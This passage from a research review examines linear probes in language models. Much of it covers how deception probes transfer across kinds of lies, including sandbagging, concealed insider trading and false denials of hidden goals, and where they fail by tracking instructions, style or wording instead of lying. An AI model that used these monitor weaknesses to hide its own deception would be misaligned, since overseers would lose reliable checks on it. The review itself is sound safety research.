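| (0, 1) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

Most of the variation in the mean difference's scores is noise from the first dimension. A source probe that picks up the same noise correlates strongly with the mean difference, while the better probe looks almost unrelated to it. Many steering vectors are mean differences, so researchers who use one as the reference can't rely on the relationship between weighted cosine and transfer.

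Tasks with small Fisher distances do not all fall on one line. A weighted cosine of 1 means only that the source probe is as good as the best linear probe, which may itself be poor. In the two-dimensional example, the Fisher distance is 1.1 and the highest possible AUROC is 0.79, but the straight line would give 1.06. The slope at s = 0 is 0.25 for a Fisher distance of 1, 0.40 for 2 and 0.47 for 3. In simulated tasks with distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line fit with an R² of 0.67.

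Unequal classes also change the slope. If a fraction π of the examples are positive, the factor of ¼ in step 1 becomes π(1 − π). When the Fisher distance is large, a probe with an AUROC of 0.76 has a weighted cosine of 0.45 if the classes are balanced, 0.29 if 10% of the examples are positive and 0.10 if 1% are. In simulations where the share of positives ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84. This problem could easily arise in practice, because lies and sabotage are usually rare in a model's ordinary output. Luck and Hutson describe the same problem for correlations with labels and recommend calculating as if the groups were the same size. Weighting the two classes equally when computing Σ would do the same here.

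The assumption that scores are normally distributed seems to matter less. Only the AUROC formula in step 2 needs it. Most scores in the real datasets were close to normal, with sycophantic lying the main exception. The line also stayed nearly straight in simulations with clearly non-normal distributions.

### Why the fit is so good

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report Fisher distances between 22 and 2,725, but the true distances are probably much smaller. A probe with a true signal-to-noise ratio of 20 would almost never rank a pair of examples wrongly, and they say only that each task's own probe had an AUROC above 0.95, for which a ratio of 2.3 is enough. The reported distances therefore don't establish that every task is safely beyond the third of these problems.

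The values are probably large because each came from about 2,000 examples or fewer, in spaces of 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, some direction generally gives all the positive examples in the sample one score and all the negative ones another. Neither class has any scatter along that direction, so the Fisher distance would be infinite without regularisation. The measured distance can therefore be large even when probes for the task do badly on new examples.

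This helps explain the close fit. The reference probe's scores are almost perfectly correlated with the labels on the half of the data used to fit it. Even at the smallest reported distance, 22, the correlation is 22/√(22² + 4) = 0.996. The experiments used logistic regression rather than the discriminant as the reference, but the two gave similar weighted cosines, differing by less than 0.07 on average. So the R² of 0.98 is roughly the fit between two measures of the same source probe's success on the target: its correlation with the labels on one half and its AUROC on the other. These should agree unless the halves are small or unusual.

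### What it is worth without target labels

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte list the need for labelled target data as a limitation. The method doesn't retrain the source probe, but it needs labels to train the reference. A researcher with those labels can compute the source probe's AUROC on the same examples. With 100 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of only about 0.04.

Labels are hard to get where a forecast of transfer would be most useful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) treats as realistic a case where a developer has only a few examples of misaligned behaviour, too few to set any aside for validation. That developer can't train a good reference probe, or any reference probe for a new kind of lie if there are no examples of it.

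The relationship is more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it. Ying and colleagues apply it to the seven-dataset study by Azizian and colleagues, where the plain cosine was only moderately correlated with transfer. They argue that the plain cosine was a poor measure of similarity. This is plausible, but their truth datasets do not include those seven.

However, a better cosine would not have changed the transfer failures in that study. A low weighted cosine also doesn't show whether two tasks lack a shared direction or the source probe missed it. In the three-axis example, it is only 0.316 even though the tasks share an axis. The weighted cosine can't help with alarm thresholds either, because, like AUROC, it doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores.

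Once a researcher has stored the reference probe and the covariance, they can use the weighted cosine to check any number of new source probes without going back to the target's examples. This could help if the examples are confidential or too large to share, but someone still has to label them first.

### A reference direction found without labels

As a way around the need for labels, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains how it works. The researcher collects pairs of sentences that assert and deny the same thing, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", without recording which is true. The probe gives each sentence a probability of being true, p⁺ for the assertion and p⁻ for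 the denial, and training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe when both are near one half. But other properties besides truth can differ consistently between the members of a pair. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that CCS can pick out a more prominent feature instead, such as agreement with a character's preference stated in the prompt. This would be a serious fault in a reference direction for sycophantic lying.

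CCS has also been unreliable in practice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports accuracies of 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, even with the best layer and the better of the two possible signs. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), only 70 of 100 CCS runs reached 90% accuracy on generic yes-or-no questions, and the directions from those runs could still fail after a long conversation.

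If the reference is poor, the weighted cosine measures agreement with whatever that reference detects. In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference had a weighted cosine of 0.99 with a probe whose AUROC was 0.64, and a CCS direction that tracks the wrong feature could mislead in the same way. CCS also doesn't determine the sign of its direction, so in the three-axis example a researcher using it would need to label at least a few examples to know whether to predict an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.32.

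Comparing several source classifiers also avoids the need for labels. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, study a pattern in which classifiers' accuracy on new data rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar data, and the rate at which pairs of classifiers agree follows the same trend. Agreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on the new data. They prove that the pattern arises for linear classifiers when each class is normally distributed, and confirm it on corrupted images. Moving from factual statements to sycophantic lies is a much larger change than corrupting an image, and several probes could agree on the lies because they all rely on the same misleading feature.

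## When a deception probe fails on a new kind of lying, is the information missing?

The information is usually present. When a probe for one kind of deception fails on another, a probe trained on the second kind tends to work well in the same model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and nine of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples. So the activations nearly always contain something that separates lies from honest answers, but it is less clear what that is. Different kinds of deception may share a subspace that the first probe failed to isolate, or each kind may have its own mechanism. The probes may also be picking up surface cues, such as wording or instructions that happen to accompany lying in one dataset.

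### Recovering the signal with labels from the new task

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Each scenario gave the model an opportunity to lie, and GPT-4o labelled the responses. Without the ambiguous ones, 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses remained. They then tried the probe on three other datasets:

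- **Insider Trading Report:** the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to admit it in a report.
- **Insider Trading Confirm:** the model has already hidden its use of inside information, and a follow-up question asks it to confirm that it used none.
- **Sandbagging:** instructions tell the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

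Yoo and Skapars tested whether the information was missing by training new probes on labelled examples from each target dataset, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These probes did well on all three datasets, so the information was there, and the role-play probe had failed because it combined the components in the wrong way.

They next asked whether a probe trained only on role-play could succeed with fewer components. A greedy search chose them:

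1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each of the 100 components in turn. Each time, train a probe on the role-play examples using only the components in the set, and measure its AUROC on the target.
3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until none raises the AUROC by more than 0.001.

The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for sandbagging. The table compares the AUROCs. Its last column uses components chosen from descriptions by a language model, a method explained below.

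| Target | Role-play probe | Probe trained on target | Role-play probe, greedy components | Role-play probe, components chosen by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | – | – |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The greedy result is an upper bound on transfer because the method uses target labels to choose the probe's components. Yoo and Skapars chose the components on four-fifths of the target data and scored the probe on the rest, which guards against overfitting. But there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components out of 100, so the choice can still carry a lot of information about the target.

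### Why a probe's weights do not identify the right components

A simpler method is to keep only the components that a probe weights most heavily. Yoo and Skapars chose components using either a role-play probe or a target probe, then retrained on role-play data. With the role-play probe's top components, the retrained probe transferred no better than the original. With the target probe's top components, it worked well for Insider Trading Report but had a below-chance AUROC on sandbagging.

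This can happen when a component separates the classes strongly in both datasets but in opposite directions. For example, three components might have independent noise of standard deviation 1, with an average difference between deceptive and honest examples of (3, 1, 1) on the source and (−3, 1, 1) on the target. The source probe then has an AUROC of 0.07 on the target, while a probe trained on the target has 0.99. Both probes give the first component the largest weight in absolute value, so ranking components by either probe's weights selects the one that reverses. A greedy search leaves it out, and a source probe trained on the other two reaches 0.84.

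The search does not show that one subspace works for every kind of deception. No component was in the final selections for all three targets, and the two insider-trading selections had none in common. Five components were in two selections, compared with about four expected from random selections of the same sizes. As with the sparse probes in the seven-dataset study, these counts may understate the real overlap.

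### Choosing components without target labels

Yoo and Skapars also looked for useful components without any target data. For each of the 100 components, they showed GPT-5 mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. It rated no component above 6, and it rated 19 of them 6 in both of two runs.

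A role-play probe restricted to those 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy result on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on sandbagging. Insider Trading Confirm had little gap to close. The restricted probe also did better than probes using the 19 components with the most variance or the 81 left over, although the comparison did not include random sets of 19. Because the same 19 components helped on more than one target, this result is better evidence for a shared subspace than the greedy search is.

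However, the descriptions suggest that the shared feature may be a style of speaking. GPT-5 mini described one component as denying or deflecting versus providing details, and another as hedging in the style of public relations. Its explanations include the caveat that honest people also deny things and hedge.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose a subspace differently. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. For most pairs of datasets, probes restricted to the top three components transferred better than ordinary probes.

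In the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found the opposite. Probes on the three persona components had an average AUROC of 0.64 on other datasets, compared with 0.73 for ordinary probes. But when they added characters who falsely deny knowing something, along with honest counterparts, a probe using the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations reached an AUROC of 0.92. This probe also transferred better than ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma models, but worse in Qwen.

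### Does deception need many directions?

The signal may instead be spread over many weak features. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using honest and deliberately false answers to the same factual questions. Probes limited to the first principal component had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while those using five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. Kumar concludes that a single direction loses 20 to 40% of the signal.

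The experiment does not support that conclusion. Any linear probe uses a single direction, and Kumar's full linear probes scored at least 0.998 on the same data, so one direction was enough. The result shows only that the first principal component is a poor direction for detecting lies.

Kumar also tested whether the differences between deceptive and honest activations form a subspace. For each question, Kumar subtracted the honest activation from the deceptive one, then compared the principal components of these difference vectors with a permutation baseline. To build the baseline, Kumar flipped the sign of each difference vector at random and recomputed the components, 1,000 times. A component counted as structure if its variance exceeded 95% of the baseline values. No component did in any dataset, and Kumar takes this as evidence for many scattered features rather than a coherent subspace.

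But this baseline can hardly detect a subspace. Along any one direction, the variance of the differences Δ is

variance = average of Δ² − (average of Δ)²

Variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average difference. Flipping signs leaves the first term unchanged and usually brings the second close to zero, so the flipped data tend to have more variance than the real data. For example, the differences 3, 2 and 1 have a variance of 0.67. Flipping the second gives 3, −2 and 1, with a variance of 4.22. The more consistently deception shifts the activations, the further the real variance falls below the flipped baseline. If the analysis does not subtract the average, flipping changes nothing. Kumar's reported ratios of real to baseline variance, which run from 0.80 to 1.00, fit this account. Sign flips are suitable for testing whether the average difference is larger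 than chance, but not for counting dimensions.

Kumar's transfer results are stronger evidence that the directions differ between datasets. In the 27B model, a probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-played deception and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Retraining the probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset did not improve average transfer. These failures do not show whether the model represents the lies differently or the datasets contain different cues.

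### Dividing lies into types

If each kind of lie has its own mechanism, a probe designed for that kind should work best. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, omission and misleading framing of true claims, and notes that most benchmarks test fabrication. Natarajan and colleagues used 16 narrower types, including white lies, bluffs and concealment. For each type, they wrote an honest and a deceptive system prompt, placed the same factual statements after both, and trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations to tell which prompt the model had received.

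The types fell into a few groups when they compared the probes' scores on the same responses:

- Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie had an average correlation of 0.85.
- Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth and lying under pressure had a looser one of 0.53.
- Backstabbing, hoax and pretence had one of 0.59.
- Counterfeiting stood alone.

Oddly, forgery resembles a white lie more than it resembles counterfeiting. Only the prompts differed between probes, so the groups may partly reflect how Natarajan and colleagues worded the prompts.

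Across ten datasets, a probe with a general prompt had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised this to 0.721, and the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because each dataset's probe was chosen after the results were known, and the best of 16 probes would look good even if the types were meaningless.

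Two further tests suggest that some of the advantage of targeted probes is real. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On test data generated for each type of lie, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. Targeted probes therefore help if the type of lie is known, but many types evidently have something in common.

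*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) varied the type of lie in the training data. Among fabrication, omission and exaggeration, none worked best on every test set, and training on a mixture of all three was never best. In a Mistral model, the paper's standard linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.13 on the set where models deny having hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on half of that set reached about 0.95 on the other half. But this second probe read the activation after a follow-up question about deception, so some of the information it used may not have been present in the original reply.

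### Lies with and without an instruction to lie

Most training sets get their lies by instructing the model to lie, but a monitor needs to catch lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in Llama 3.1 70B, using some prompts that told the model to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive. The deception directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission.

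A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The difference was much larger when probes had to distinguish between fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified over 99% of honest answers, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified at least 92% of instructed responses in every class.

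Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on them has to rely on features that also work elsewhere, while a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on an easier cue, the instruction itself. Steering transfer showed the opposite asymmetry, as vectors from instructed lies were generally more effective.

Other detectors have done much worse on spontaneous lies. According to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for two model sizes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Luikham's two sets of prompts had the same basic format, with a scenario and a true fact followed by a question about it, which may have made transfer easier.

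### Probes that learn the instruction instead of the lie

Kumar's data contain direct evidence that the probe was detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied. Depending on the model, 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses still contained the correct answer. In the two models that Kumar checked, the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both.

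von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a range of published probes for such cues. They had three models answer factual questions both normally and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. With each answer under its original system prompt, most probes did well, but they could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed the true and false answers under the same character's prompt.

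Another test measured whether the probe tracks truth or obedience to the prompt. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]", which is incorrect but in the requested format. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
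|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts, plus prompts that demand the wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first row is relevant to Yoo and Skapars, who trained on the same kind of role-play. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' new probe. Its extra training examples separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the obedience test is expected. The rise from 0.89 to 0.98 under the character's prompt is more informative because it suggests removing a misleading cue also helps on lies the probe was not trained on. But other misleading cues remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones but had an AUROC of 0.17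 under the character's prompt.

Style can mislead a probe too, though the size of the effect depends on the layer. Kumar's probe for the 27B model averaged 0.49 when prompts asked for answers in styles such as pirate speech or sarcasm. In a second experiment, which used a different layer, a probe trained without extra styles averaged 0.92 on four styles. Kumar reports that adding four other styles to the training data raised that average to 0.98, so most of the recovery came from changing the layer.

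### When lies and honest answers use the same words

Surface cues in the reply cannot help a probe if the lie and the honest answer are identical. In the hazardous-knowledge set for Llama 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer." On these replies, their three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions, since 2.5% of all random directions scored above 0.73. The persona directions had therefore mostly been responding to the wording of denials on the hazardous-knowledge set.

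They then built a direction for knowledge by writing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, and taking the difference between the average activations. This direction had an AUROC of 0.79 on the identical denials in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, above the range for random directions in both. It barely exceeded that range in Qwen and fell inside it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so a difference in topic may explain part of the result.

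Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained a much stronger result after training a probe on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. They tested it on two fine-tuned models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one had it. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on the training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The two models could differ in other ways, but a probe that had learned only wording or instructions would not be expected to separate their denials.

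Surface cues are the best-supported explanation for many of the failures, because changing or removing a cue changed the scores in controlled tests. But they can't explain why some probes work on identical text. A partly shared representation would explain both this and the success of the components chosen by description. *Rift* reports that a probe trained on lies in English perfectly detected lies in four other languages, though it tested only instructed lies in small models.

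The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker. Different cues would also produce poor transfer between datasets, and the gains from targeted probes are modest. Hollinsworth and colleagues' result counts against entirely separate mechanisms, but their probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, so it may have learned several signals of deception rather than one that all lies share.

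## How are the tasks themselves laid out inside a model?

A model's activations reflect which task it is doing, such as translating a word or naming a capital, as well as properties such as truth. For many simple tasks, a single vector taken from one prompt makes the model perform the task on a new question. Small models trained on artificial data represent a few familiar tasks in a low-dimensional subspace and can handle unfamiliar tasks outside that subspace. In language models, related tasks use some of the same components. At some tokens, activations identify the task but can't make the model perform it. Most of this evidence concerns steering from one prompt to another on the same task, not transfer between task families.

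### Turning worked examples into a vector

A prompt can specify a task by example. After "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a capable model answers "late", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites and no weights change. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson showed that a single activation can stand in for the examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated their procedure:

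1. Write a prompt with several question-answer pairs, then a dummy question and the cue for an answer. The dummy keeps the answer to the real test question out of the vector.
2. Record the activation at the last token before the answer, at one layer.
3. Give the model a new question without any examples, and overwrite the activation at the same position and layer with the recorded one.
4. Try this at several layers and keep the one that gives the most correct answers. It is usually near the middle of the model.

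The recorded activation is called a task vector. In 2024, Todd and colleagues built a similar object, the function vector, from the outputs of attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer's attention mechanism. They used only heads that had a causal effect on the task.

Many later studies subtract a baseline so that the vector contains only what the task adds. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, use the same questions with and without an instruction or examples:

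task vector = average of (activation with task information − activation without it)

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, instead subtract the average activation over all the tasks. The choice of baseline can greatly change how similar two tasks look. Suppose three tasks have average activations of (5, 1, 0, 0), (5, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1), and prompts without task information average (0, 0, 0, 0). If we subtract the average for prompts without task information, any two task vectors have a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96, because they share a large first component. Subtracting the average over all the tasks removes that component, and the cosine becomes −0.5. For K equally distinct tasks, this second method gives a cosine of −1/(K − 1), so we should expect unrelated tasks to have a negative cosine rather than a cosine of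 zero.

A task vector can also contain several kinds of information. For classification tasks, Horiba and colleagues split it into three parts. One raises the scores of all the permitted answers, such as "positive" and "negative", another favours the correct answer over the others, and the third is whatever remains. They built the first two from the vectors that the model's output step uses for the answer words. Each part had roughly the intended effect when added alone. Changing the proportions also improved accuracy on most tasks, although adjusting random directions sometimes helped too, so this is not the only useful way to divide the vector. Two tasks with the same answer words have the same direction for permitted answers by construction, so their task vectors might look alike even if the model reaches its answers in different ways.

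### Mixing the tasks a model already knows

Nobody knows exactly which tasks a language model's training data contained, so Yan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each task was a six-sided die with its own biases, and each sequence was a series of rolls. In the others, each task was either a set of linear regression weights or a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The sequences had no task labels, so the model had to infer the task from the sequence itself.

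If the possible dice are known, the best prediction is an average of each die's probabilities for the next roll, weighted by the probability that the die produced the rolls so far. For example, suppose three equally common dice land on six with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. After two sixes in a row, the likelihoods are 1/4, 1/36 and 1/144, so the probabilities that each die produced the rolls are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02.

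Yan and colleagues found that the activations mix the task vectors in about these proportions:

activation ≈ overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + effect of the current token

Here θ₁ to θ₃ are the task vectors, and the weights β are nonnegative and add up to 1. The three vectors are the corners of a triangle. The activation starts near the centre and moves towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

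In models trained on three tasks, this formula accounted for nearly all the variation in most layers, and the weights closely followed the true probabilities. The fit was worse in the last layers, where the effect of the current token depended on the task. For Markov chains, the formula explained only 52 to 60% of the variation in the last two layers.

The model also uses this mixture to make its predictions. Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the activation with a randomly chosen mixture and checked whether the output matched the predictions expected for that mixture. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Steering failed when they kept the same plane but assigned the corners to the wrong tasks or rotated the triangle, so knowing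 which subspace contains the tasks is not enough to steer between them.

### What happens with an unfamiliar task

A model that can only mix known dice will predict a new die badly, unless the new die resembles a mixture of the others. A model that instead estimates the new die's biases from the rolls in the sequence can't keep all its task information in the triangle, because a triangle has only two dimensions and a die has five free numbers (six probabilities that add up to 1). Yan and colleagues prove a version of this argument, but their proof does not require the additional directions to be at right angles to the triangle.

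To see when a model learns the second method, they varied the training data. Three major tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and 2ᵐ minor tasks shared the other 10%. With m = 10, each of the 1,024 minor tasks supplied about one sequence in 10,000. Models trained on few minor tasks behaved as if every new task were a mixture of known ones. Models trained long enough on many minor tasks estimated the new task from the sequence.

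The activations also changed during training. At first, the subspace of the major tasks captured much of the activation for unfamiliar tasks, but when there were many minor tasks, that share later fell almost to zero. However, a plane in these models' 128-dimensional space captures only 1.6% of a random vector's squared length on average, so almost any unrelated vector would be nearly orthogonal to it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the overlap fell to the level expected by chance.

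Stronger evidence came from a search for a few directions, at right angles to the major-task subspace, whose removal most harmed performance on held-out minor tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the model lost on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A value above 100% means the model did worse than it did without any context.

| Experiment | Task subspace removed: familiar | Task subspace removed: unfamiliar | Second subspace removed: familiar | Second subspace removed: unfamiliar |
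|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by 3% or less. The search for the second subspace considered only directions at right angles to the first, so the right angle between them is not a finding. The important result is that each subspace matters for one kind of task and hardly at all for the other. Yan and colleagues subtracted more than the whole component along the second subspace, so removing only that component might have had a smaller effect.

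Someone who mapped task directions in these small models using common tasks would have missed the subspace that the models relied on for new tasks. Changing the mapped directions would have had little effect on the new tasks.

### How varied the training has to be

Yan and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of data per task. When they increased the number of minor tasks but kept the data for each constant, the change no longer appeared within the range they could test. Making the model wider or training it longer only delayed the change. A model apparently learns to estimate new tasks when it sees each task too rarely to memorise it.

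In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a more complicated pattern, with two thresholds in the number of Markov chains used to train two-layer transformers. Below the lower threshold, the network memorised the chains and did not generalise to new ones. Above the upper one, it generalised throughout training. Between the two, it generalised for a while and then switched to memorising. The generalising period grew as the number of chains approached the upper threshold, roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance made the period about four times as long.

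Gibson and colleagues also traced how the network memorised and how it generalised. It memorised by pooling information from the whole sequence to identify the chain, then retrieving that chain's stored probabilities. It generalised with an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. They suggest that the lower threshold depends on which mechanism forms first, and the upper one on how many chains the network can encode. This explanation gives capacity a larger role than Yan and colleagues' does, and neither study shows which one applies to large language models.

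### Do language models show the same pattern?

Yan and colleagues looked for the triangle in 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks such as English-to-French translation and antonyms. As the number of examples grew, activations for ordinary tasks moved towards the correct corner. For unnatural versions, which changed the input word or the answer in an odd way, activations stayed nearly orthogonal to the task subspace. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. The team did not intervene on the activations, and a low overlap is even less surprising in a space of several thousand dimensions than in one of 128.

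They also gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct statements written from the point of view of one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This resembles updating a probability, but the true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers couldn't compare the weights with them as they had for dice.

Some tasks may have no task vector in this sense. In a fourth artificial experiment, the model had to keep track of a balanced string of brackets scattered among random symbols. With dice, the task and the current token almost fully determined the model's activation after enough rolls. With brackets, the activation also depended on the whole bracket string so far. The number of open brackets left 58 to 84% of the variance unexplained, while the full string left about 3%. Averaging such activations would discard most of the information the model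 needs.

### When training makes a direction parallel across contexts

Whether two tasks end up with a shared direction also depends on training. The theory by Yang and colleagues that related the parallelism score to probe errors also describes how the score changes as a network learns. They consider objects with two properties, shape and colour, and ask whether the difference between squares and circles points the same way for red objects as for blue ones. The cosine between the two differences has the same form as for truth directions under negation. If s is the effect of shape alone, and i is an interaction at right angles to it that reverses with colour, then

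cosine = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = ‖i‖² / ‖s‖²

For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, Yang and colleagues solve the course of training exactly. The cosine ends at

final cosine = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target))

where ν_input and ν_target measure the interaction in the raw inputs and in the outputs the network has to produce. If the targets have no interaction, the final cosine is 1 whatever the inputs look like. This happens when the network has to report shape and colour separately. If it instead has to assign each of the four combinations to its own category, the cosine between the target differences is 0.

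They also derive a formula for deeper linear networks, assuming that every layer contributes equally. The table gives some values calculated from it.

| Cosine in the inputs | Cosine in the targets | Final cosine, one hidden layer | Final cosine, six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

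Depth therefore makes directions more parallel only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs. In that case, the cosine between the directions also rises from layer to layer within one network. That would fit the finding that truth directions for plain and negated statements become more aligned across the layers of Llama models, though the theory does not cover such models.

A direction that looks shared can also become less so later in training. If the input and target cosines add up to more than zero and the initial weights are very small, the cosine climbs almost to 1, stays there for a long time, and then falls to its final value. With large initial weights, it never rises far above the final value. Measuring the same network at different points in training could therefore give different answers about whether two contexts share a direction.

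The result changes in networks with nonlinear steps, such as the widely used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With interaction-free targets, a two-layer ReLU network reaches a cosine of 1 only if the cosine in the inputs is not negative. As the interaction comes to dominate the inputs, the final cosine approaches −1, and a probe trained on red objects would rank blue ones in reverse order. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, applying ReLU or one smoother function can't itself make positively aligned directions more parallel, and generally makes them less parallel.

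They tested this last prediction in Gemma 4 E2B by switching off the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part just before the activations they measured. For all 18 pairs of languages, the directions from one language to the other became more parallel across words. But probe accuracy on new words rose by only about one percentage point on average.

The exact solutions assume two contexts, symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal. Language models learn from actual next words, which are noisy targets, so the theory gives no reason to expect perfectly parallel directions in them.

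### Which parts of a model do tasks share?

Tasks can share components even when they don't share directions. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for shared components in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers. They divided it into 144 attention heads and 24 feed-forward weight matrices, for a total of 168 units. For each of 12 tasks, they wrote 100 examples with five paraphrases each and computed the gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error. They then compared each unit's main gradient directions across tasks. These directions are in weight space, so they can't serve as probes or steering vectors.

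The tasks formed four families: comparing numbers, subject-verb agreement, recalling facts, and a group with two pronoun tasks and one about people's professions. Two other tasks fell outside these families. They were naming an object's colour and indirect object identification, which means working out who received something in a sentence.

Nine attention heads in layers 0 to 2 served every task. The family-specific and task-specific units were attention heads in layers 7 to 11, with none in layers 3 to 6.

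Zhang and colleagues tested these labels by restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with a set of units and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one changed. The table leaves out the colour and profession tasks.

| Units | Number comparison | Agreement | Factual recall | Pronouns | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (9) | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 1.25 to 1.47 | 1.82 to 4.51 | 0.86 |
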